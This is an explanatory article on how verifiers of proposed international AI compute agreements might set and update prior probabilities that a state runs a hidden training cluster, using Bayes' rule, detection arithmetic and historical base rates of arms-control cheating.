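# Where prior probabilities of a clandestine AI training program come from

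## What does a prior probability mean here, and how much does it decide?

A prior probability, or prior, is the probability a person gives to a claim before considering a particular piece of evidence. The posterior is the revised probability after considering it. Both terms belong to Bayesian probability theory. The same idea applies when arms inspectors ask how much a search that found nothing should reassure them.

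The claim at issue is that a state has a clandestine training program. Such a program is AI training, run by or for the state on computing power it conceals, that an international agreement forbids or requires its members to declare. No agreement of this kind is in force, but researchers have drafted several, and much of the drafting concerns how to catch violators.

### What the proposed agreements would limit

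Developers train the most capable AI models on thousands of specialised chips that run for months in large data centers. Very few firms make these chips, and chips are easier to count than ideas or data, so most proposals rely on controlling the hardware. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which cap the computation in a training run at levels from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP (floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps). *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the largest training runs of 2024 at about 10^25 FLOP.

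The strictest of the four is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. Under the treaty's central rule, as described in MIRI's short post *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), owners would have to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, and a coalition led by the United States and China would monitor what the clusters do. The H100 is a data-center chip from the American company Nvidia. One H100-equivalent is computing capacity equal to the peak performance of one H100, whatever chips supply it.

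Plan A, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is looser. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two countries would let training continue in data centers open to each other's auditors, under a capability limit that they raise together.

All such schemes give the verifier (an international inspectorate, or a government relying on its own intelligence) two different jobs, which Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) distinguish in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. The verifier must check that declared computing does what its owners claim, and that nobody is doing large-scale computing they have not declared, including in hidden data centers. Checking a declared site is mostly a matter of engineering and access. The verifier has to search for undeclared sites, using satellite images, electricity records, customs and financial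 data, informants, and short-notice inspections. Wasil and colleagues review ten methods and list ways to evade those that a government can use without the other side's consent, such as putting a data center underground or inside a power station, or cooling it by pumping its heat into a lake.

Suppose the verifier searches and finds nothing. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a state can easily show that something exists but can hardly ever show that something does not. Letting inspectors into a declared data center, for example, doesn't show that there are no undeclared ones. The same problem arose in arms control, where US Secretary of State George Shultz, defending a missile treaty before the Senate in 1988, conceded that there was "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification". Harack and colleagues think the world's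 finite stock of chips eases the problem for AI, because the more chips inspectors can account for, the fewer remain for anyone to hide.

How much a null search (one that finds no sign of a program) should reassure people depends as much on how likely the program was beforehand as on how good the search was.

### Bayes' rule and the null search

In words, the rule multiplies the prior probability that the program exists by the chance that the evidence would turn up if it did. It does the same for the case in which the program does not exist, then rescales the two results so that they add up to one.

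As a formula, for a hypothesis H and evidence E:

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / [P(E given H) × P(H) + P(E given not-H) × P(not-H)]

For a null search it becomes simpler. Let p be the prior, and let d be the detection probability, the chance that the search would have found the program if it existed. If the program exists, the search misses it with probability 1 − d. If it does not exist, and the search never raises a false alarm, the search is certain to come back empty. So:

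posterior = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + 1 − p]

Among a hundred hypothetical states with a prior of 50% each, fifty have a program and fifty do not. A search with d = 90% finds 45 of the programs and misses five. That leaves 55 states with a clean result, of which five, or 9.1%, have a program.

The table gives the posterior for a range of priors and searches. Its last column shows how good the search must be for a null result to bring the probability down to 1%.

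| Prior | Posterior if d = 50% | Posterior if d = 90% | Posterior if d = 99% | d that brings the posterior to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.01% | none: already there |
| 10% | 5.3% | 1.1% | 0.1% | 90.9% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 9.1% | 1.0% | 99.0% |
| 80% | 66.7% | 28.6% | 3.8% | 99.7% |

The 90% column represents a very good search. If it finds nothing, someone who began at 10% is left with about a 1% probability that the program exists, and may well consider the matter closed. Someone who began at 80% is left with a probability above 25%, which few governments would find reassuring. A weak search (d = 50%) barely changes anyone's estimate, so the posterior mostly reflects the prior.

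The same rule has a second form that makes the division of labour plainer. Odds are a probability divided by its complement, so 80% is odds of 4 to 1 and 10% is odds of 1 to 9. In this form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the program exists, divided by its probability if the program does not. For a search that finds nothing and has no false alarms, the ratio is 1 − d, where d is the probability that the search would detect an existing program. A search with a 90% chance of detection therefore cuts anyone's odds to a tenth of what they were. The ratio between two people's odds stays the same, which causes most disputes over searches that find nothing.

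False alarms alter the picture only a little. If the search wrongly flags an innocent state 10% of the time, the likelihood ratio for a null result is 0.1/0.9 instead of 0.1, and a prior of 50% falls to 10% instead of 9.1%. (They matter far more when a search does report something.)

Doubt about d itself weakens the evidence from an empty search more. Suppose the verifier thinks the search either catches 99% of programs or, if the other side has found a way to evade it, only 50%, and considers the two equally likely. The chance of a miss is then the average of 1% and 50%, or 25.5%, and nearly all of that comes from the worse case. If the search finds nothing, a prior of 50% falls only to about 20%. Such doubt is realistic, since Koopmanschap and Barten write that it is hard to estimate from public information what intelligence agencies can achieve by combining all their methods.

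For the same reason, a second search does not always help. If two searches each have a 90% chance of detecting an existing program and they fail independently, the chance that both miss it is 1%. But that chance may still be 10% if both searches tend to miss the same programs, for instance because both depend on spotting cooling equipment from above.

Reaching the figures in the last column of the table also requires inspections. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) works through a case with a deliberately huge stock of 2.5 billion AI chips, in which a serious violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 of them. For a 90% chance of catching it, inspectors would need to examine between 58,000 chips a year for the largest violation and 580,000 for the smallest. If a fraction f of the chips is in illicit use, the probability that n random draws all miss them is (1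 − f)^n.

For a violation of 50,000 chips, the same arithmetic gives about 120,000 examinations to bring a prior of 10% down to 1%. A prior of 50% takes about 230,000, and a prior of 80% about 300,000. The number of examinations rises much more slowly than the prior odds because each further batch of clean draws multiplies the odds down again. The calculation assumes that every chip is equally likely to be drawn. A chip in a building that inspectors do not know about cannot be drawn, so for hidden clusters d has to come from a less exact method than sampling theory.

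### A prior of what, exactly?

"The probability that they are cheating" has no definite value until someone defines cheating. The definition must specify at least the actor, the size, the period, and whether idle chips count.

The running example is State A, an invented country that has signed an agreement of the kind described above. Other members suspect it of hiding a training cluster of at least 50,000 H100-equivalents within two years of the agreement's start. For now, that hypothesis has a prior of 10%, chosen only for illustration.

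State A's cluster is physically large. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, so the cluster would need about 65 megawatts. They also note that chips do about 1.6 times more work per watt each year. At that pace, a cluster with the same capacity would need only about 25 megawatts if it used chips two years newer than the H100. The cluster is small as a share of the chips in circulation. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought at least 290,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025.

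The prior can only rise as the size threshold falls, because any cluster of at least 50,000 H100-equivalents is also a cluster of at least 1,000. The probability of detection falls along with the threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten report a test of software that finds data centers in satellite images. It found every facility above 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, and missed all four of the smaller ones in its sample. This was a single small study, and nobody had tried to disguise the buildings. They conclude that with active concealment, even clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, regards clusters of about eight H100s as effectively undetectable.

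Here is what this does to State A. The priors and detection probabilities are invented, and only their direction follows the evidence just given.

| What State A is hiding | Prior | Chance that the search finds it | After a null search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing of 1,000 H100-equivalents or more | 70% | – | 80.5% |
| A cluster of 1,000 to 50,000 | 20% | 20% | 18.4% |
| A cluster of 50,000 or more | 10% | 90% | 1.1% |

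Two officials with the same beliefs and the same search could read this table and correctly report different chances of a hidden cluster. The chance is 1% with a threshold of 50,000 and 20% with a threshold of 1,000.

The right bar depends on what the agreement forbids. An H100 performs very roughly 10^15 operations a second at its peak. If State A's engineers got 40% of that from each of 50,000 chips, they would pass the strictest proposed ceiling, 10^24 operations, in about 14 hours. The loosest, 10^27, would take them 19 months, which only just fits within the two years. An analyst concerned with the loosest ceiling can ignore a cluster of 1,000 chips, but that cluster would pass the strictest ceiling in about a month.

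**Actor.** Scher distinguishes covert state projects from established AI companies and from rogue academics with few resources. The hypothesis about State A covers only a program run by or for the state. A company that breaks the rules without its government's knowledge would be a separate hypothesis, with different motives and means, and including it would raise the probability. A cluster that State A secretly rents in a third country does count, because the state is still concealing it. But a search confined to State A's own territory has little chance of finding that cluster, so d must be lower.

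The word "cluster" can mislead in a similar way. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will be able to train large models across many separate sites with little loss of efficiency. Fifty sites of 1,000 chips each could then do the work of one site of 50,000, while each looks like an ordinary commercial building in satellite images. In the State A example, chips that work together on one training run count as one cluster wherever they are. This definition raises the prior somewhat and makes the search considerably weaker.

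Wasil and colleagues treat unauthorized data centers and unauthorized training runs as distinct violations. A warehouse of unplugged chips is not yet either one, though a treaty may well require its owner to declare them. A state may hoard chips as insurance against the agreement's collapse and never switch them on, so the prior for hoarding should be higher than the prior for training. Idle chips also draw no power and give off no heat, so a null result from thermal imaging is almost no evidence against a hoard. State A's hypothesis is about training, so a hoard counts only once someone trains on the chips.

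### A probability at the start, or a rate per year?

The period needs more care than the other three, because a single number such as 10% over two years can describe quite different worries.

The prior may be the probability that State A hid chips before it signed and began training on them at once. That probability does not grow with time, because State A either did this at the start or did not. The prior may instead concern the risk, each year, that a new leader, a crisis or a rival's breakthrough could lead an honest state to start cheating. In that case it should be a yearly rate.

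To convert a probability P over T years into a constant yearly rate r, set (1 − r)^T equal to 1 − P, which gives:

r = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

A 10% probability over two years corresponds to a yearly rate r of 5.1%. The probability over T years is P = 1 − (1 − r)^T, so at that rate the chance that State A has started a program at some point reaches 23% after five years and 41% after ten. If the whole 10% applied to the start of the period, it would still be 10% after ten years. With a probability s at the start and a yearly rate r after it, the total is 1 − (1 − s)(1 − r)^T. For example, a start probability of 6% and a rate of just over 2% a year also give 10% over two years, but about 24% over ten.

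A constant rate is a convenient assumption. States may be most tempted to start a secret program early, while inspectors are still learning the job, or later, when better chips and algorithms have made a small cluster worth having.

The distinction changes how much a null search lowers the probability of a program. Suppose inspectors search State A at the end of the first year, with d = 90%, and find nothing. If all the risk lay at the start, the probability for the two-year period falls from 10% to 1.1%. If the risk arrives at 5.1% a year, the same search lowers the probability that a program already exists to about 0.5%, but it can't detect one that starts later. The second year adds another 5.1%, so the probability for the whole period is still 5.6%.

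A prior is always prior to some particular piece of evidence. The posterior from this year's search, plus a year's worth of new risk, is the prior for next year's search. If an analyst has already used last spring's satellite images to lower the prior, using them again to lower the posterior would count them twice.

For long agreements, the yearly rate is probably the most important number to debate. Astral Codex Ten reports an AI Futures Project estimate that a state that had hidden 1.5% of its computing power would need more than a decade to turn it into a decisive advantage. If that estimate is right, the hypothesis to test should cover ten years or more, and even a careful two-year figure covers only part of that period.

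### What a prior can rest on

The 10% for State A has been arbitrary so far. An analyst could get such a number in roughly three ways, and in practice would mix them.

An analyst can estimate the prior by counting what share of the states that joined comparable agreements in the past cheated. This gives a base rate, which is appealing because other people can check the count. The analyst can also reason about State A itself, asking whether its leaders want a hidden program (motive), whether they have the chips, power and people for one (capability), and whether they could keep those resources out of the verifier's accounts (opportunity). A third option is to ask people who know the country and the technology for their judgment. They will draw on both past cases and reasoning about causes, in proportions they may be unable to state.

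A frequency and a prior probability can both be written as 10%, but they are different kinds of number. A frequency is a fact about a group. If 10 of 100 treaty members cheated, the frequency is 10% no matter who counts. State A's program either exists or does not, so a 10% probability that it exists is a degree of belief, a measure of how uncertain someone is given what they know. State A's leaders know whether there is a program, so their probability is close to 0 or 100%. Two outsiders with different information may reasonably hold different probabilities.

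A degree of belief is still not arbitrary. Someone who sincerely holds 10% should be willing to take either side of a bet at nine to one, and should give any larger cluster a probability of no more than 10%. Across many such judgments, about one in ten of the claims they rate at 10% should turn out true. But the outcome in State A alone cannot show that the number was wrong. If inspectors find a program there next year, 10% may still have been a fair reading of the evidence at the time.

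The prior can also be a range. An analyst who can say only that it lies between 5% and 20% can put both ends through the formula. After a null search with d = 90%, this gives a range of 0.5% to 2.4%. If every figure in that range would lead to the same decision, the analyst doesn't need to narrow it.

A frequency measured in a group of states becomes a prior for State A only when someone judges that State A is enough like the members of that group. State A belongs to many groups at once, such as states that signed arms control treaties, states with a large chip industry, and states with a rival they fear. Each group has its own rate of cheating, and analysts cannot determine which group to use by counting cases.

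## How often have states cheated on arms control agreements?

A base rate for State A starts from a list of past cases, and the list depends on what counts as cheating. For a prior about a hidden program, the relevant cases are those in which a state accepted a limit and then concealed weapons, material or work that the limit forbade. States also break agreements openly, by announcing that they no longer feel bound or by keeping inspectors out, and several well-known tallies mix open breaches with secret ones.

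### The nuclear cases

Most known cases fall under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968. It lets five states keep nuclear weapons and commits all other members never to acquire them. Those members declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors verify the declarations through checks called safeguards. Until the 1990s, inspectors rarely looked beyond declared sites. Many members have since accepted an Additional Protocol, which makes it much easier for inspectors to visit undeclared sites.

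Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* lists seven states that pursued nuclear weapons while belonging to the treaty. Dates for secret programs are approximate, and historians disagree about some of the dates below.

| State | What it hid | Roughly when | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Several routes to enriched uranium | 1982–1991 | Inspectors searched the country after it lost the 1991 Gulf War |
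| North Korea | Plutonium, later uranium enrichment | 1985–2003 | IAEA inspectors found a discrepancy in 1992 |
| Libya | Black-market centrifuges and a bomb design | Early 1980s–2003 | Western governments seized a shipment, and Libya gave the program up |
| Syria | A reactor in the desert | 2001–2007 | Israel found it and bombed it |
| Iran | Enrichment plants and experiments | 1985–2003 | An exile group named the sites in 2002 |
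| Yugoslavia | Weapons research | 1974–1987 | Former scientists described it after the country broke up |
| South Korea | Attempts to buy plutonium technology | 1975 | American officials noticed and pressed Seoul to stop |

The seven programs ran for a total of about 85 years, an average of 12 years each. IAEA inspectors were the first to detect only one, North Korea's, when their initial inspections showed that the country had processed more plutonium than it admitted. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities without the inspectors noticing. The older safeguards were not designed to find such facilities. None of the seven states acquired a bomb while it was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006, three years after it left the treaty.

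Some smaller reporting failures are hard to classify. In 2004, South Korea told the IAEA that its scientists had separated a little plutonium in 1982 and enriched a fraction of a gram of uranium in 2000. Egypt also had unreported experiments. Baker treats both countries' experiments as small-scale research outside any weapons program, so his list of seven excludes Egypt and includes South Korea only for its conduct in the 1970s.

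The Additional Protocol has a much cleaner record, though a short one. Baker finds only one state, Iran, that appears to have pursued a weapon while applying the protocol. Inspectors found uranium particles at all three suspect Iranian sites they sampled, and Iran struggled to explain them.

### Germs, gas, a radar and a missile

The largest secret program was probably the Soviet Union's biological weapons program. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans germ weapons but provides no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped sponsor the convention while expanding a program that came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them in a nominally civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax killed more than 60 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, and the Soviet authorities blamed tainted meat. *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (Ford 2020) reviews the US government's compliance reports,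 which began in 1984. The first report accused the Soviet Union of running an offensive biological program, and the US government concluded that the anthrax had come from a weapons facility. In 1989 a senior scientist from the program defected to Britain and described it. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the program in 1992.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack on the suburbs of Damascus, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which foreign ships carried away for destruction. Inspectors kept finding gaps in the declaration. In April 2017 Syrian aircraft dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun, so Syria must still have had stocks. The government kept the rest of its program secret until it fell in December 2024, more than eleven years after Syria joined the convention.

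The Krasnoyarsk radar is a doubtful example of secret cheating, because the radar itself could not be hidden. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 required large early-warning radars to be on the edge of a country and face outward, so that they could not guide a nationwide missile defence. In the early 1980s American satellites spotted one under construction deep in Siberia. The Soviet Union said that it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. According to *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019), Soviet planners had apparently chosen the site for convenience, and the radar was unsuitable for guiding a missile defence. Moscow concealed the radar's purpose for about six years. In 1989 Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze conceded "a clear violation", and by 1991 the Soviets had begun dismantling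 the radar.

Russia's 9M729 cruise missile is a clearer case. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. According to the American account that Ford gives, Russia began developing the missile covertly, probably by the mid-2000s, and started flight tests in 2008. American officials first complained to Moscow in May 2013, after something like eight years of development, and had probably known about the missile for part of that time. They made the matter public in 2014. Russia denied any violation throughout and deployed several battalions of the missile. The United States left the treaty in 2019.

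### Germany between the wars

The oldest cases come from the Treaty of Versailles, which limited Germany's forces after the First World War. German firms moved forbidden arms work abroad and recorded tanks as tractors. *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge, 2026), a book from an American think tank sceptical of arms control, dates the first violations to 1919. Hitler's government stopped hiding them after 1933. Germany had concealed the earlier violations under what Dodge calls nearly ideal conditions for verification, because for several years Allied inspectors could go almost anywhere in the country at any time. Britain and France had clear evidence of the violations but did little about them.

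Later treaties limited the size of individual warships. Germany announced the battleship *Bismarck* at 35,000 tons, but it displaced 41,700, 19% more. The cruiser *Admiral Hipper* was officially 10,000 tons but actually 14,475. Dodge writes that every large German warship of the 1920s and 1930s broke the relevant agreement. The British Admiralty did not accept the true size of the *Bismarck* until 17 months after sinking it, when the Soviet navy handed over its own estimate.

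Historians disagree about whether Germany complied with the Anglo-German naval treaty of 1935. Lippert (2025), in *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe*, a doctoral thesis from Leiden University, describes the treaty as respected during its short life, partly because Germany could not build up to the limits. The treaty capped the German fleet as a whole at 35% of the British, and Germany stayed under that total while lying about the size of individual ships. Whether an analyst records compliance or a violation therefore depends on whether they code the treaty by its main limit or check each ship.

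### One record, many rates

To calculate a base rate, an analyst has to divide the number of cases by a total, such as the number of states in the treaty. The NPT is the clearest example because both its members and the states that cheated are easy to count.

Baker notes that nonproliferation treaties commit all but ten of the world's states to going without nuclear weapons. The United Nations has 193 member states and two observer states, so 185 of those 195 are under such a commitment. Adding North Korea, which has left its treaty, and Yugoslavia, which no longer exists, brings the total to about 187. Seven of these states cheated, or 3.7%.

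Most of those members could never have built a bomb. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 provides a rough list of states that could at least have tried, because it cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it. Negotiators chose these states because they had taken part in the talks and had nuclear reactors. Excluding the five recognised nuclear powers, as well as India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, leaves 36. Only three of the seven states that cheated (Iran, North Korea and South Korea) are among them, and adding the other four makes 40. Seven out of 40 is 17.5%. That is somewhat too high, because the count adds the cheating states missing from the list but not any honest states with small reactors that were also missing.

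Counting by treaty gives different figures. Baker's study covers sixteen nuclear agreements: the NPT, five regional nuclear-weapon-free zones, six treaties between Washington and Moscow, and four test bans. If we count only secret weapons work, states have cheated on two of them, the NPT and the INF Treaty, or 12.5%. Adding the Krasnoyarsk radar, Soviet underground tests that leaked radioactive material into the air, and Russia's refusal to admit inspectors under New START, the last treaty limiting its long-range nuclear weapons, raises the total to five, or 31%.

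The share of treaties that at least one member has violated is a poor guide to how likely any one member is to cheat, because a treaty with more members is more likely to include a cheater. Suppose that every member of every treaty has a 3.7% chance of cheating, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n members cheats is 1 − (1 − 0.037)^n. That is about 7% for a treaty with two members and 99.9% for one with 187.

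The last common unit is the party-year, meaning one state belonging to the treaty for one year. The NPT had very roughly 150 non-nuclear members on average over its first 50 years, which makes 7,500 party-years. Seven programs began in that time, so the chance that a given member started one in a given year was about 0.09%. But the average program ran for 12 years, so programs were running in about 85 party-years, and a random member in a random year had a 1.1% chance of having one.

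| What the analyst divides | Cases | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members that ever had a secret weapons program | 7 | about 187 | 3.7% |
| The same, only members with reactors | 7 | about 40 | 17.5% |
| Nuclear treaties with secret weapons work | 2 | 16 | 12.5% |
| Nuclear treaties with any notable breach | 5 | 16 | 31% |
| Programs started, per party-year | 7 | about 7,500 | 0.09% |
| Party-years with a program running | 85 | about 7,500 | 1.1% |
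| The same, only members with reactors | 85 | about 1,700 | 5% |

These rates all come from much the same events, but they measure different things, and the highest is more than 300 times the lowest. Most of the rows don't apply to State A, because they include states with no means of cheating, and State A has a chip industry or at least access to chips. A verifier who wants to know whether a program exists today needs the share of years with a program running, which is 5% among members with reactors. A verifier who wants the chance that a new program starts in the coming year needs the rate of starts, which is about 0.4% (7 out of 1,700) for the same members. The 17.5% is the chance that such a state cheats at some point over several decades, so using it for a two-year window severely overstates the chance of cheating.

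### Why the published tallies disagree

Ford wrote his review while he was an Assistant Secretary of State, and it covers only Russia's conduct since the Cold War. He judged that Russia had kept the three treaties on long-range nuclear arms and that its record was ambiguous on plutonium disposal and missile exports. He called its record "problematic" on eight agreements or promises: intermediate-range missiles, chemical weapons, biological weapons, conventional forces in Europe, notice of military exercises, observation flights under the Open Skies Treaty, short-range nuclear weapons, and nuclear testing.

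Eight out of thirteen is 62%, though Ford does not calculate the percentage himself. Using that figure as a prior for a hidden program would be a mistake. Russia publicly announced in 2007 that it was suspending its part in the treaty on conventional forces, and it openly restricted observation flights. Several of the other items were political promises that were never legally binding. According to Washington, four of the thirteen involved secret weapons work: the missile, chemical agents, the biological program, and very small nuclear tests. That is 31%, still far above anything in the NPT record for a typical member.

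The review also shows how much one state's conduct can change. Ford finds aggressive cheating in the early 1980s, a marked improvement from the late 1980s through the 1990s, and a return to cheating as relations worsened in the 2000s, so an average over the 36 years doesn't describe any of those periods well.

Dodge's account is harsher and broader. She writes that arms control history is "littered with agreements that adversaries have violated", and argues that authoritarian states comply only until an agreement stands in their way. She counts refusals of inspection as violations, along with forbidden weapons, which raises her total. Ford called New START a success story in 2020, but Russia later kept American inspectors out, the State Department declared in 2023 that it could not certify compliance, and President Vladimir Putin suspended the treaty that February. Dodge therefore lists it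 among the broken agreements. A senior American official said at the time that there was no sign of Russian noncompliance. Dodge replies, reasonably, that such signs are hard to find once inspections have stopped.

Her book can't be used to estimate how often states cheat, because she chose its cases to illustrate mistakes in American policy and included little about agreements that an adversary quietly kept. Her claim is about hostile autocracies whose goals the treaty obstructs. It should be tested against all such states, and Ford's own findings count partly against it. By his account, Russia was complying with New START in the same years it was deploying the forbidden cruise missile.

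Baker reaches his milder conclusion because he asks how often monitoring missed a serious violation. For each of his three groups of treaties, he looks at the strongest monitoring system in wide use and finds no known major failure and at most a few known attempts to cheat. Across the INF Treaty, START and New START, he finds a single allegation of serious secret cheating, the 9M729 missile, and he tentatively credits American intelligence with catching it. Dodge treats the same missile as proof that Moscow cheats. The two views are compatible, but only the fact that Russia tried bears on the prior probability of cheating, since whether the Americans noticed bears on the probability of detection.

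He also studies only nuclear agreements, which leaves out the Soviet biological program and Syria's chemical weapons, two of the worst cases on record. Restricting the count to the strongest systems removes more cases, because governments usually strengthened a system after someone had cheated on the weaker one. Iraq is the main example.

Lippert's Leiden thesis classifies 37 agreements on conventional arms in Europe since 1918. Going by his table, 18 succeeded, 10 failed, 4 were in between, and events overtook the other 5. These scores cannot serve as rates of compliance, because he measures success by whether the main parties avoided conflict over the issue. A treaty can therefore fail even though everybody kept it, as the naval treaty of 1935 did, and the INF Treaty counts as a partial success in spite of the missile. The scores also depend on judgment. The Lausanne agreements of 1923,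 on Turkish and Greek demilitarised areas and the Black Sea straits, are listed as a success in one table but as unsuccessful in Lippert's appendix.

The short explanations in that appendix are more useful than the scores. They cover 19 agreements or groups of agreements and mention plain breaches of four: the peace treaties after the First World War, the Soviet-Finnish treaty of 1940, the INF Treaty, and the Minsk agreements on eastern Ukraine. Finland broke the 1940 treaty by going to war, and the parties to the Minsk agreements never really observed them. The other two breaches involved secret weapons work. That is two of the 19, or about 11%, which rises to three, or about 16%, under Dodge's reading of the German warships.

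| Tally | What counts | Scope | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | Broken laws and broken promises, secret or open | Moscow, 1984–2020 | Trouble with most agreements, but not those on long-range nuclear arms |
| Dodge | Violations, evasions and refusals of inspection | Adversaries of democracies since 1919 | Cheating is normal |
| *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* | Serious violations, above all those that monitoring missed | Nuclear treaties | Few known attempts under the strongest systems |
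| Lippert | Conflict between the parties | European conventional arms since 1918 | About half succeeded |

### Cheating that never came to light

Every figure so far rests on cases that somebody discovered. If a share d of secret programs eventually comes to light, then:

true number of cases ≈ known cases / d

This d covers every route by which a secret can get out, including defectors, wars and changes of government, over all the years since, not just detection by a single search. If d is 90%, the seven known nuclear cases imply about eight in all. If d is 50%, they imply 14, or 35% of the 40 members with reactors. If d is 25%, they imply 28, or 70% of those members. It is hard to believe that so many weapons programs escaped notice.

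That implausibility is one of the few limits on d, which nobody can observe directly. Baker offers two more reasons to think d is high for nuclear weapons. States want such weapons for deterrence and prestige, which both depend on others knowing about them. Of the ten states that have acquired them, only Israel and South Africa were slow to say so. New leaders also tend to reveal what their predecessors hid, as they did to varying degrees in Yugoslavia, Brazil, South Africa, Iraq and Libya.

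The argument from prestige applies only to programs that succeed, because a state whose program failed or that lost interest has nothing to boast about. Six of the seven known cases ended without a bomb. If most programs end quietly without a bomb, those are also the cases most likely to be missing from the list.

Countries that outsiders later got to examine provide a better check. When inspectors entered Iraq in 1991, they found a nuclear program far larger than foreign governments had suspected. The US government had known about the Soviet biological weapons program in outline, but its full size emerged only after the Soviet Union collapsed. After Muammar Gaddafi fell in 2011, Libya's new government reported chemical weapons that he had withheld from his 2004 declaration. In all three countries, the secret came out because the state had lost a war or collapsed. Some of these cases might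 still be rumours if those governments had survived. But such states are not typical, and they may well cheat more than others.

A count of known programs also leaves out undetected ones that are still running. If seven programs lasted 85 years in total over a 50-year period, on average 1.7 of them were active at any moment, most of them unknown to inspectors. A count made in 1985 would have missed nearly all of Iraq's and Iran's work. A count made today probably misses a similar amount, unless inspection has improved a good deal since. The IAEA's own conclusions don't make it clear whether it has. For 2021, the agency was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with an Additional Protocol in force had undeclared nuclear activities. An unfinished evaluation is not evidence of cheating, but it doesn't allow an analyst to count those 60 states as compliant either.

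The chance of detecting a violation differs between treaties, which distorts comparisons of their known violations. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, so a short list of known violators is weaker evidence of compliance there than it would be under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### Accusations that were wrong, late or convenient

Some accusations of cheating have also been wrong. American compliance reports in 1984, 1985 and 1988 raised the possibility that the Soviet Union was exceeding a limit on the size of its underground nuclear tests. From 1987 American and Soviet scientists measured tests together, and Ford writes that the results showed the Soviets had not been cheating. The 1984 report also charged Moscow with involvement in the use of toxin weapons. Part of the evidence was a yellow powder from Southeast Asia, which independent scientists later identified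 as bee droppings. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq over weapons programs that had ended years before.

If a share f of the accusations on a list is false, the correction becomes:

true number of cases ≈ accusations × (1 − f) / d

If 20% of accusations are false (f) and 50% of cheating is detected (d), the true number of violations is 1.6 times the number of accusations. The two errors cancel when f equals 1 − d, for instance if a tenth of accusations are false and a tenth of cheating goes undetected. For the seven nuclear cases, f is close to zero because most of the governments, or their successors, have admitted the work or left physical evidence of it. Lists of Russian violations depend more on American intelligence that Russia disputes.

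Politics affects even true accusations. Podvig and Woolf point out that Washington publicized the Krasnoyarsk radar shortly after President Ronald Reagan had announced his Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile defence plan incompatible with the ABM Treaty. A Soviet violation helped the administration answer its critics. The radar did break the treaty, so it stays on the list, but a government with less to gain might have settled the matter quietly and left no public record.

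Governments that have staked their reputation on a treaty have the opposite incentive, and Dodge is most persuasive on this point. When doubts arose about the *Bismarck*, a British naval planner who had helped negotiate the 1935 treaty replied that the main safeguard was the signatories' good faith. By the time American officials accused Russia in public over the 9M729, more than a year had passed since they raised it in private, and six years since the first flight test. A tally of official accusations thus depends partly on who was in office. The American tallies also leave out complaints from the other side. Baker mentions several Russian allegations against the United States, which he considers minor or tenuous.

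### Do states sign only what they would have done anyway?

A low rate of cheating might mean that states take their promises seriously, or that the promises required little of them. Scholars of international law have debated this since the 1990s. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that states generally keep their agreements, and that when they don't, the usual causes are vague wording, a lack of money or skill, and the time it takes to change an institution. In their view, deliberate cheating is rare, and patient consultation works better than punishment.

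George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that states mostly choose to join agreements that require little more than they would have done anyway. Good compliance with these agreements therefore doesn't show how states would behave under one that required them to change substantially. They measured the depth of an agreement by how far it moves states from what they would otherwise have done. Members can gain more by cheating on a deeper agreement, so it needs more enforcement.

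Podvig and Woolf conclude that several nuclear arms control treaties simply ratified forces that Washington and Moscow would probably have chosen anyway. By the time the ABM Treaty limited missile defences, the Soviet Union had already cut back its program and the US Senate had come close to ending funding for the American one. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 is an extreme example. American intelligence agencies said that they could not confidently verify it on its own, but they expected Russia to comply because it could not afford to keep more warheads. Ford lists Russia as having kept that treaty, but an analyst can learn almost nothing from this about how Russia behaves when a limit stops it from doing something it wants to do.

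Suppose 80 of a treaty's 100 members have no use for the forbidden weapon and the other 20 want it. If four of those 20 cheat, the cheating rate is 4% among all members but 20% among those that want the weapon. A state known to want the weapon should get a prior near the higher figure.

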